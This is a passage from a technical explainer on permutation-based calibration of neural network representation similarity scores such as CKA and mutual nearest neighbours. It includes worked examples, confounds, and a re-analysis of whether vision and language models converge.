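Here s_max is the highest possible score, which is 1 for CKA. If a measure has no known maximum, Gröger and colleagues report the excess s − τ without dividing it by anything.

The p-value measures the strength of the evidence that the networks are related at all. The calibrated score measures how far the similarity exceeds chance, from 0 at or below the threshold to 1 for perfect similarity.

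### Four inputs, worked exactly

Models A and B have only four inputs, so we can go through all 24 orders instead of sampling them. Model B's activations are two 1s and two −1s, which can fall on the four inputs in six ways:

| Model B's activations after shuffling | Orders that produce them | CKA with Model A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | 0.71 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 4 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 4 | 0.71 |
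| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 4 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 |

Model A gives opposite activations to inputs 1 and 2, and to inputs 3 and 4. CKA is 0.71 when Model B also gives opposite activations within each pair, and 0 otherwise.

The observed score is 0.71, and 16 of the 24 orders give a score at least that high, so the p-value is 16/24, or 0.67. The 24 orders already include the true one, so we don't need to add 1. At the 0.05 level, the threshold is the 23rd-lowest of the 24 scores, which is also 0.71, so the calibrated score is 0.

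No result for Model A could be significant with these inputs. If we compare it with a copy, CKA is 1, but 8 of the 24 orders also give 1, because they only swap inputs within a pair or swap the two pairs. So the p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. The threshold is also 1, so the formula for the calibrated score becomes 0/0.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-value of a permutation test cannot be below 1/n!, where n! is the number of ways to order n inputs. For four inputs the limit is 0.042, and symmetries like Model A's raise it. The limit soon becomes negligible as inputs are added, since ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders.

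### A realistic case

With hundreds of inputs, one has to sample the shuffles. Suppose K is 200 and α is 0.05. The pool has 201 scores, and 0.95 × 201 is 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st lowest score.

Suppose also that two wide layers have a CKA of 0.80 and that the threshold is 0.62. The calibrated score is

(0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

so the similarity covers 47% of the distance from the threshold to a perfect score. The same CKA of 0.80 between two narrow layers with a threshold of 0.05 would give a calibrated score of 0.79.

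If none of the 200 shuffled scores reaches 0.80, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. This is the smallest value that 200 shuffles can produce, so it is the same whether a score is just above all the shuffled ones or far above them, whereas the calibrated score differs between the two cases.

### Why false positives stay below the chosen level

If the null hypothesis is true, we could randomly shuffle one network's inputs before the analysis without changing the probability of any result. The observed pairing would then itself be a random shuffle. Each of the 200 later shuffles, applied on top of it, would also be completely random and independent of the rest. All 201 scores therefore come from the same process, and nothing distinguishes the observed score from the others. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable.

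The observed score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 201 positions in the sorted list. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, which has probability 10/201, or 4.98%. Ties can only lower this probability, because a score that equals the threshold does not exceed it.

The argument doesn't depend on the similarity measure, the width of the layers or the distribution of the activations. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives a formal proof along these lines. The argument assumes only exchangeability, which can fail, for example, when inputs come in related groups.

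The calibration works only if the pool includes the observed score. Leaving it out makes the p-value b/K, the share of shuffled scores that reach the observed one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. At a nominal level of 0.05, the actual rate is 5.5% with 200 shuffles and 9.5% with 20.

The error is more serious when there are many tests, because b/K can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a p-value of zero. Adding 1 to both b and K avoids this without extra computation.

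The add-one p-value is very slightly too large when shuffles are drawn independently, because a shuffle might reproduce the original order. With hundreds of inputs, this practically never happens. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the assumptions and proofs behind Phipson and Smyth's formulas.

### Adapting the procedure to Grassmann distance

A small Grassmann distance means two subspaces are similar, so an observed distance in the lower tail of the shuffled distances is evidence of a relationship. With 200 shuffles and a level of 0.05, the threshold λ is the 11th smallest of the 201 distances. The observed distance is below λ only if it is among the ten smallest, which again has probability 10/201 under the null hypothesis. For the p-value, b is now the number of shuffled distances no larger than the observed one.

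Hu and colleagues report the margin λ − d, where d is the observed distance. A positive margin means that the leading subspaces are closer than the threshold λ. Their printed formula for the threshold uses a high quantile, which is right for CKA, but a distance requires a low one. If λ were the 191st smallest distance instead of the 11th, about 95% of unrelated pairs would have a positive margin.

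The margin is in radians, and its largest possible value is the threshold λ, reached when the subspaces coincide. λ depends on the number of dimensions p. Suppose that, with 1,000 inputs, λ is 3.35 for p = 5 and 6.48 for p = 20, slightly below the chance distances. A margin of 1.5 is then 45% of the maximum for p = 5 but only 23% for p = 20. Comparing margins between pairs of networks is therefore safe only if p is the same for every pair.

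Dividing the margin by the threshold would solve most of this problem. The result, (λ − d)/λ, is 0 at the threshold and 1 for identical subspaces. The calibrated-score formula gives the same value if we first convert the distance to a similarity by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1.

The shuffles take little computation, because reordering the inputs only reorders the entries of each left singular vector. One can compute the singular value decompositions once, then for each shuffle reorder the rows of V, compute UᵀV, and find the singular values of that small p-by-p matrix.

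### Calibrating the best of many layer pairs

When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the shuffled scores have to be maxima too. Gröger and colleagues' procedure for this is:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer of the first model with every layer of the second, and record the maximum.
2. Draw one random order and apply it to every layer of the second model.
3. Compute the whole grid of similarities again and record its maximum.
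4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled maxima, then compute the threshold, p-value and calibrated score from the maxima as before.

The earlier proof still applies because the maximum over layers is also a score computed from the two models. The same steps work for other summaries, such as the average of the ten highest scores.

All the layers have to share one shuffle because layers of the same model resemble one another, so if layer 5 scores highly by chance, layer 6 probably does too. A shared shuffle preserves this correlation. If each layer were shuffled separately, the scores would vary more independently and the highest score would usually be too high, making the test too strict.

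Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum has the opposite fault. Each pair of unrelated layers has about a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold, so if a 12-layer and a 24-layer model are unrelated, about 14 of their 288 layer pairs will pass on average. Even if the similarity between neighbouring layers leaves only 20 effectively independent comparisons, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. This is why separate calibration failed to remove the effect of depth in Gröger and colleagues' synthetic models.

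### Layers with different chance levels

Calibrating the maximum controls false positives, but it can hide real similarity if chance levels differ between layer pairs. Suppose one pair has a chance level of 0.60 and an observed CKA of 0.61, and another has a chance level of 0.05 and an observed CKA of 0.50. The second pair is clearly related. But the observed maximum is 0.61, and the shuffled maxima will nearly all come from the first pair. If the threshold calculated from those maxima is 0.62, the calibrated score for the two models is 0.

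Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibration can change the ranking of models. They compared four families of language models with 17 vision models, and in every family the threshold for the maximum CKA closely followed the highest chance level among the layer pairs. If that chance level rises faster with model size than the observed maximum, calibration can turn an increase in similarity into a decrease. In the LLaMA-1 family, the average rank correlation between model size and maximum CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after.

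LLaMA-1 has only three sizes in this comparison, so neither number is good evidence of a trend. The reversal still matters because both analyses used the same representations. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would stay positive if each layer pair was calibrated before taking the maximum, but it was −0.88.

A safer approach is to use a measure whose chance level is the same for every layer pair, such as mutual k-nearest neighbours or debiased CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that, over all possible shuffles of n inputs, debiased CKA has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), whatever the layers. For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.0014. In the four-input example, debiased CKA is 0.50 for 16 of the orders and −1 for the other 8, which averages to 0. Across the four families, calibration changed the size correlations for these two measures by at most 0.06.

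### Tests of the method

Gröger and colleagues checked the false-positive rate on pairs of unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. They used 200 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05. In all the configurations they report, at most 5% of pairs exceeded the threshold, as the proof requires. Calibrated scores stayed at zero for normally distributed noise and for noise in which extreme values were much more common.

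To measure power, which is the probability of detecting a relationship that exists, they added a shared signal to both matrices. The detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger. Signals spread over five or ten dimensions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals in one dimension. When noise completely masked the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores were close to zero.

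*Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that, with a suitable kernel, the probability that the HSIC permutation test detects any given dependence approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. Shuffling does not change the norms in CKA's denominator, so HSIC and CKA rank the shuffles identically and have the same p-value. The result therefore also holds for CKA with the same kernel. The linear kernel is not suitable, because it can miss nonlinear relationships.

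Gröger and colleagues repeated the calibration with 50 random seeds and found that the threshold stabilised by about 50 shuffles. With fewer than 50, calibrated scores for unrelated data occasionally jumped above zero, but they settled near zero by 100 to 200. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. With fewer shuffles, the add-one p-value is still valid, as Phipson and Smyth explain, but the test has less power.

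Calibrating CKA takes little computation because each network's Gram matrix is computed only once, and a shuffle just reorders its rows and columns. With 200 shuffles on a single older graphics card, calibration took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual k-nearest neighbours. At that speed, calibrating CKA for the 288 layer pairs in the earlier example would take about six seconds. Procrustes distance and measures based on canonical correlations take longer because Gröger and colleagues' method repeats a matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

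### Testing many pairs of models

Studies that compare many models need a further correction, since some pairs will pass by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 204 pairs of vision and language models with 500 shuffles each. It used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as Gröger and colleagues did. This procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × j/m, and declares all results up to that position significant.

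The number of shuffles matters more here. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. A Bonferroni correction for 204 tests requires a p-value of about 0.000245 or lower, which takes at least 4,079 shuffles. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict, but with 500 shuffles, pairs with the smallest possible p-value are significant only if there are at least nine of them or enough other pairs also have low p-values.

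### Other ways to use the shuffled scores

Gröger and colleagues compared the calibrated score with three alternatives based on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the shuffled scores. The table shows all four scores for the realistic case, assuming μ is 0.60 and σ is 0.012.

| Correction | Formula | CKA = 0.59 | CKA = 0.61 | CKA = 0.80 | CKA = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
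| Null-centred | s − μ | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Chance-corrected | (s − μ)/(1 − μ) | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Z-score | (s − μ)/σ | −0.8 | 0.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

On unrelated data, the calibrated, null-centred and chance-corrected scores all had suitable baselines for every measure tested. A disadvantage of the null-centred score is that its maximum depends on the chance level. The chance-corrected score seems better for averaging over many pairs of networks, because it can be negative. The calibrated score sets every result below the threshold to zero, which discards information about weak similarities.

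The z-score was less reliable because the shuffled scores can be skewed. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) derives the skewness of the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data. The skewness is proportional to the product of two numbers, one for each layer, that describe how unevenly the variance is spread over that layer's patterns. In the extreme case, where each layer has a single pattern and CKA is a squared correlation, a threshold taken from the normal distribution would give a false-positive rate of about 6.8% instead of 5%, and 3.8% instead of 1%.

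Z-scores also grow with the number of inputs, even when the similarity stays the same. For two layers with one pattern each and a CKA of 0.25, the z-score is about 17 with 100 inputs and 176 with 1,000.

One limitation of the calibrated score is that it depends on the scale used to express similarity. If we convert CKA to an angle, the observed 0.80 becomes 36.9 degrees and the threshold of 0.62 becomes 51.7 degrees. The observed similarity then covers 29% of the distance from the threshold to a perfect score, instead of 47%. Calibrated scores for different measures, such as CKA and mutual k-nearest neighbours, are therefore not directly comparable. The p-value is the same on both scales because it depends only on the order of the scores. The calibrated score also falls slightly with a stricter significance level, because the threshold rises.

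### Comparison with debiased CKA

In Gröger and colleagues' experiments with 1,024 inputs, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The reason can be seen from the approximate formulas for noisy layers, in which the measured CKA is (nρ² + d)/(n + d) and the chance level is d/(n + d). Substituting both into the chance-corrected formula gives exactly the true CKA, ρ². For example, with a true CKA of 0.25, 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs, the measured value is 0.625 and the chance level is 0.50, so the corrected score is 0.125/0.50 = 0.25. The calibrated score is slightly lower because its threshold is above the average chance score.

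Calibrated and debiased CKA differ when one layer has many more effective dimensions than the other. For example, with 1,001 inputs and participation ratios of 900 and 100, the chance level is 0.30, but CKA cannot exceed 0.60 because one layer's variance is spread much more evenly than the other's. Calibrated CKA therefore cannot exceed 0.43, so a low value may partly reflect this limit. Debiased CKA can still be close to 1 if the inputs are about equally far from the average activation.

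Debiased CKA needs no shuffles, but it doesn't provide a p-value or correct for choosing the best of many layers. Hu and colleagues combine the two methods by computing CKA with the unbiased estimator of HSIC and then calibrating it with 200 shuffles.

### Origins of the method

Ronald Fisher described permutation tests in 1935, assuming that one would try every possible order. In 1957, Meyer Dwass proposed sampling the orders at random. In 1967, Nathan Mantel applied the idea to two tables of distances to test whether disease cases that were close together in space were also close together in time. The Mantel test correlates the two tables, then applies the same reordering to the rows and columns of one table. Permutation calibration of CKA does the same with Gram matrices.

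Statisticians also used shuffling to test the RV coefficient. Josse and Holmes note that trying every order takes too much computation beyond about 15 inputs, so researchers either try a sample of the orders or avoid shuffling by fitting a smooth curve to the exact mean, variance and skewness that the shuffled scores would have. In machine learning, Gretton and colleagues proposed a permutation test for HSIC in 2005. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) describes the test as keeping one variable in order, shuffling the other many times, and taking a threshold from the right tail of the resulting scores.

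The method of calibrating a maximum comes from Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 book on testing many hypotheses at once, and brain-imaging researchers later adopted it. Westfall and Young also described a version that uses the smallest p-value instead of the largest score. This version would suit layers with different chance levels, because it compares each layer pair with its own shuffled scores before choosing the best. Gröger and colleagues applied these methods to neural network representations, extended them to other summaries of the layer grid, and rescaled the result so that perfect similarity remains 1.

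## What a result above chance does and does not show

When a similarity score exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores, it is tempting to conclude that the two networks have learned the same structure. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The inputs are exchangeable, so shuffling shows what scores unrelated networks would produce.
2. The agreement comes from what the networks learned, not from properties of the inputs that almost any network would preserve.
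3. The agreement is large enough to matter.
4. The shared structure is usable, so that, for example, a classifier trained on one network also works on the other.

A permutation test assumes the first premise, and a low p-value is not evidence for the other three.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, and in a language model each token's activations also depend on the tokens before it. Activations therefore tend to change gradually along a text, as they do along a film or a brain recording. Two series that change gradually often rise and fall together by coincidence. Shuffling the rows of one network's activations removes this gradual change, so the shuffled scores underestimate the similarity expected by chance.

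Suppose two unrelated layers with one unit each process 1,000 consecutive tokens. In each layer, the correlation between activations is 0.9 for neighbouring tokens and decays geometrically with distance. The average CKA is about 0.0095, compared with 0.001 after shuffling. About half of such pairs would be significant at the 5% level.

Repeating stimuli adds rows to the matrices without making chance scores much less variable. If a study shows 100 photographs ten times each, the matrices have 1,000 rows, but chance scores vary about as much as they would with 100 rows.

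Gröger and colleagues note that the remedy is to allow only shuffles that preserve the dependence among the inputs. When the inputs come in groups, there are two main ways to do this. The first is to shuffle whole groups, for example by keeping all ten presentations of a photograph together. The number of groups then limits how small the p-value can be. With five documents, for example, there are only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't be below 0.008. The second is to shuffle inputs only within their groups, which tests whether the networks agree on anything beyond group membership.

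A single long recording has no natural groups, so one can use circular shifts, which slide one series along the other and move whatever falls off the end to the beginning. Each series keeps its own gradual changes, but the two no longer line up.

### Circular shifts in a study of EEG models

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used circular shifts to compare models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers tested 14 EEG models from five families, with 7 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on recordings from six people who had watched the same 180 minutes of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. They divided the recordings into windows of 5 to 10 seconds, and ran vision models on the matching video and language models on captions of it.

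For each pair of models, they computed linear CKA and mKNN with five neighbours, and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then repeated the search for every possible circular shift, applying the same shift to all the layers of one model. Because n windows allow n shifts, including the original alignment, and they tried them all, the p-value is exact but cannot be below 1/n. The comparison between EEG models used 1,080 windows, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.0009.

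Circular shifts assume that the recording has similar statistical properties throughout. They also create an artificial jump where the end meets the beginning. Because a scene often lasts longer than a window, shifts of one or two windows may preserve some real agreement, which makes the test slightly too strict.

There was still evidence under this test that EEG models resemble one another. All 78 pairs of models from different families exceeded the null at the 5% level with mKNN, and 75 did with CKA.

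The stricter null mattered more in testing whether similarity grows with model size. Larger EEG models in the FEMBA family had higher mKNN with the vision model DINOv2. But the scores after circular shifts rose at a similar rate, so the excess over chance did not grow consistently, although all but one of these comparisons still exceeded the null. Waehner and colleagues conclude that the larger models were more sensitive to gradual changes over time, not more similar to DINOv2 in content. They saw the same pattern when they compared vision and language models with fMRI recordings from the same viewers.

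With ordinary shuffling, the chance level of mKNN would have been about 0.002 for every FEMBA model, so the rise in raw scores would probably have looked like convergence.

Similarity between EEG models did increase with a different measure of quality, how accurately a model's activations predicted 16 standard features of the EEG signal. Within families, models that scored higher on this measure were more similar to models from other families (p = 0.003 for mKNN and 0.007 for CKA). These results come from only six viewers of one television series, and the EEG models' mKNN with vision and language models was only modestly above the null.

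### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Two networks can have similar representations for uninteresting reasons, even when the inputs are exchangeable. Suppose the inputs are sentences of very different lengths, and length affects the activations in both networks. Both will then place long sentences near other long sentences. Shuffling destroys this similarity, so the unshuffled score is significant even if the networks have nothing else in common.

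Class labels and word frequency can have the same effect. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones, even among words with the same number of tokens and the same part of speech. The paper attributes this to models learning common words from more examples and so representing them with less noise. If so, the extra agreement is real, but scores from studies using common words are not comparable with scores from studies using rare ones.

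For a property with a few distinct values, such as a class label, shuffling within groups is a simple control. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a method for removing the effect of similarity between the raw inputs, such as the pixels of images. It has three steps:

1. Compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs.
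2. For each network, find the multiple of K₀ that best fits its Gram matrix K, and subtract it. The remainder is K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the two remainders, since a Gram matrix can't have them, and compute CKA.

Suppose two networks share a pattern with eigenvalue 3 that comes directly from the pixels, and each also has its own pattern with eigenvalue 1. If all three patterns are perpendicular, CKA is 9/10 = 0.9. If K₀ contains only the pixel pattern, subtracting it leaves each network with only its own pattern, and CKA falls to 0.

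Cui and colleagues first tried this correction on the first layer of image classifiers, using 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained classifier. The two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained classifier and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The correction lowered CKA to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

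A larger test compared a classifier trained on ImageNet with 50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. The random networks were made either by adding noise to the ImageNet classifier's weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer. The table shows the percentage of trained pairs that met this criterion for each block of layers.

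| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction helped most in blocks 3 and 4 and hardly at all in deeper ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes of image, or that these layers may depend on the inputs in ways that subtracting a multiple of K₀ doesn't capture.

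They also fine-tuned a language model on four languages and checked whether it changed less for languages closer to English. The rank correlation between a language's closeness to English and the fine-tuned model's CKA with the original model was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. But the correction barely improved how well CKA tracked differences in accuracy on corrupted images, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.139 to 0.145.

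Subtracting K₀ can remove too much. If two networks have both learned to use a property that is also visible in the pixels, such as a green background, the subtraction removes some of that agreement. A low corrected score therefore does not prove that the networks learned different things.

Text has no obvious equivalent of pixel similarity, so the choice of K₀ is less clear. One option is static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. If the representations of two language models share only relations that static vectors contain, context isn't needed to explain their similarity. However, static vectors are themselves learned from text, so although this baseline separates word meaning from context, it can't distinguish learned structure from unlearned structure.

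Another control is to scramble the word order of each sentence, which preserves its length and vocabulary but removes most of its syntax. If the similarity between two models stays the same, it probably does not depend on syntax. Hu and colleagues use scrambled contexts as a control in their study of concepts.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

The most direct way to test whether agreement is learned is to repeat the comparison with untrained networks of the same architecture. Nearly all the agreement disappeared when Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this for vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs of objects. They split each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models, using shuffled rows to correct for chance.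 The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale when compared with the trained models, although untrained networks shared some structure with one another.

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models had 30 to 100 times the alignment of randomly initialised ones. This ratio is hard to interpret on its own, because it becomes very large whenever the baseline is close to zero. The two scores, or the difference between them, would be more informative.

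Untrained networks do much better in comparisons with early visual areas of the brain. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning* (2026) finds that they match or exceed trained networks in similarity to the primary visual cortex (V1), and that one pass through the training data lowers this similarity by 25% to 90%. The paper attributes the result to simple image statistics that the architecture preserves without learning. But *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) shows that whether trained or untrained networks rank higher can depend on how the activations are normalised.

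Shuffling does not solve this problem. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero in Gröger and colleagues' experiment with unrelated random networks, but the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no clusters or dominant patterns. Real images and sentences have both, and random layers tend to preserve them.

For random linear layers, the effect is easy to calculate. If the inputs have a participation ratio of D, and two independent random layers each have d units, their CKA is approximately

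d / (d + D + 1)

With D = 20 and d = 1,000, the score before calibration is 0.98. After shuffling 1,024 inputs, the average score would be about 0.02, so the calibrated score would also be close to 0.98. Calibration would correctly show that the layers are related, but the relation comes entirely from the inputs. The zero scores in the experiment therefore may not carry over to structured inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* raises the related doubt that intuitions from matrices of independent random numbers may not apply to the highly structured representations of modern models.

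### Significance and size

A p-value depends on both the strength of the relation and the number of inputs. According to the formula from Shi and colleagues, the standard deviation of debiased CKA over all shuffles is 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs and 0.00014 with 10,000. A debiased CKA of 0.001 would therefore be less than one standard deviation above chance with 1,024 inputs, but about seven with 10,000. With enough inputs, almost any two networks that process the same data will have a statistically significant similarity.

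This is why Gröger and colleagues, whose 204 vision–language pairs were all significant, based their conclusions on the size of the calibrated scores and not on the p-values.

The choice of significance level matters mainly when the similarity is weak. In the earlier example with a chance mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.012, an observed CKA of 0.80 gives a calibrated score of about 0.48, 0.47 or 0.46 at levels of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. For an observed CKA of 0.625, the scores are 0.025, 0.014 and 0, so the similarity does not count as above chance at the strictest level. Gröger and colleagues repeated their vision–language analysis at all three levels and reached the same conclusions. They also recommend reporting the p-value, which does not depend on the level.

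Calibrated scores from different measures can differ widely even for the same two layers, so they can't be ranked against one another. Suppose two layers have one unit each, and the two units' activations are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 over 1,000 inputs. The calibrated CKA is about 0.25. But mKNN with ten neighbours is about 0.013, compared with 0.010 by chance, so its calibrated score is almost zero.

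CKA can also be close to zero when mKNN is high. Suppose the inputs form 100 tight clusters of 11, and two single-unit layers arrange these clusters along a line in unrelated orders. Every input has the same ten nearest neighbours in both layers, so mKNN is 1, while CKA is about 0.01. A calibrated mKNN above a calibrated CKA therefore does not show that two models are more similar in their neighbours than in their overall structure.

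Gröger and colleagues avoid this comparison by examining how each measure changes with model capability. Another approach is to compare a score with the same measure's scores for familiar pairs of models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) does this for pairs of separately trained vision and language models. These pairs sometimes aligned more closely than models trained to match images with text, but much less closely than two models of the same modality.

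### Many pairs of models

The Holm procedure corrects for multiple tests more strictly than Benjamini–Hochberg because it limits the probability of even one false positive to α. It compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

In the EEG study, the choice of correction determines whether any of the 78 mKNN results is significant. The Holm procedure would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/78, or 0.00064. With 1,080 windows, circular shifts can't produce a p-value below 0.00093, so no pair could pass, however similar the models were. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all 78 results would remain significant because every p-value is already below 0.05.

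Neither procedure makes the pairs independent. Fourteen models give 78 pairs across families, but one unusual model affects 11 or 12 of them. A count of significant pairs is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same count from pairs that shared no models.

### Whether the shared structure transfers

In 2026, an independent researcher tested whether significant similarity between language models is also useful. The experiment covered six models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, each with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. It used 10,000 text prompts and nine evenly spaced layers per model, giving 81 layer pairs for each pair of models.

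| Models | Highest debiased CKA | Mean debiased CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B and Gemma 2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |

For the pairs from different families, none of 500 shuffles reached the observed maximum or mean, so the p-values were about 0.002. With 10,000 inputs, much weaker similarity would also have passed this test. The highest score for the two Llama models came from their input layers, before most of the computation. The researcher attributed this score to their shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

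The researcher then fitted a linear map between the activations of two models, using general text. They trained a classifier on one model's activations, used the map to convert the other model's activations, and ran the classifier on the result.

A classifier that recognised sports news was 97% accurate after transfer between the two Llama models, compared with 98.6% for one trained directly on the target model. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers transferred less well. Between Gemma and Qwen, accuracy was 71% for sports news, 64% for toxicity and close to the 50% expected from guessing for sentiment.

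Predicting the next token was a harder test. A predictor transferred between the Llama models was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for one trained on the target model. A predictor transferred between Gemma and Qwen was right only 4.9% of the time. Those two models often predict different tokens for the same text, and the researcher estimated that even a perfect transfer would reach only 10.3%. A transferred predictor of the next word's part of speech did better, at 25% to 30% compared with 37.8% for one trained directly, but some of that accuracy may come from guessing the most common categories.

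The experiment suggests that a significant debiased CKA of about 0.2 can accompany very limited transfer. It doesn't establish how much structure Gemma and Qwen share, because the linear maps may have caused part of the failure. A full map between these models has about 3.5 million weights, far more than the 10,000 prompts can determine without strong constraints. A map fitted to the sports-news texts reached only 50% accuracy, worse than the map fitted to general text, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The transfer tests also covered only one pair of models from different families and one from the same family.

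## Whether vision and language models converge, before and after calibration

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. Their representations would become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learns only from images and another only from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are images and text, and the shared model represents the world that produces both.

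### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks can get closer to the best possible representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may get stronger as networks get larger.

They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one image and one caption. They consider networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With perfect training, the inner product of the activations for observations a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

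log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the value is log 4, or 1.39. Since images and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both. A vision model and a language model would therefore have the same Gram matrix up to a constant. Centring removes the constant, so their CKA would be 1.

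Real images and captions don't correspond so neatly. A photograph contains details that its caption omits, and no photograph can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that such differences limit how closely two models can align. They present this formula as only one candidate for the shared representation.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), the share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. Models that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

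They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher mKNN with the vision models. The language models most similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest mKNN was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with a chance level of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise. CKA showed only a weak trend in their experiments, which is partly why they used mKNN.

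### The re-analysis of 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison between vision and language models with permutation calibration. They used 1,024 image–text pairs from Wikipedia, 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and 17 vision models from five families. For each of the 204 model pairs, they took the highest similarity over all pairs of layers and calibrated that maximum.

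The table shows the correlation between each measure and the language model's capability, based on the ranking by Huh and colleagues. Procrustes similarity and the RV coefficient take more computation, so Gröger and colleagues calculated them only for the 48 pairs that included a DINOv2 model.

| Measure | Model pairs | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
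| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| RV coefficient | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

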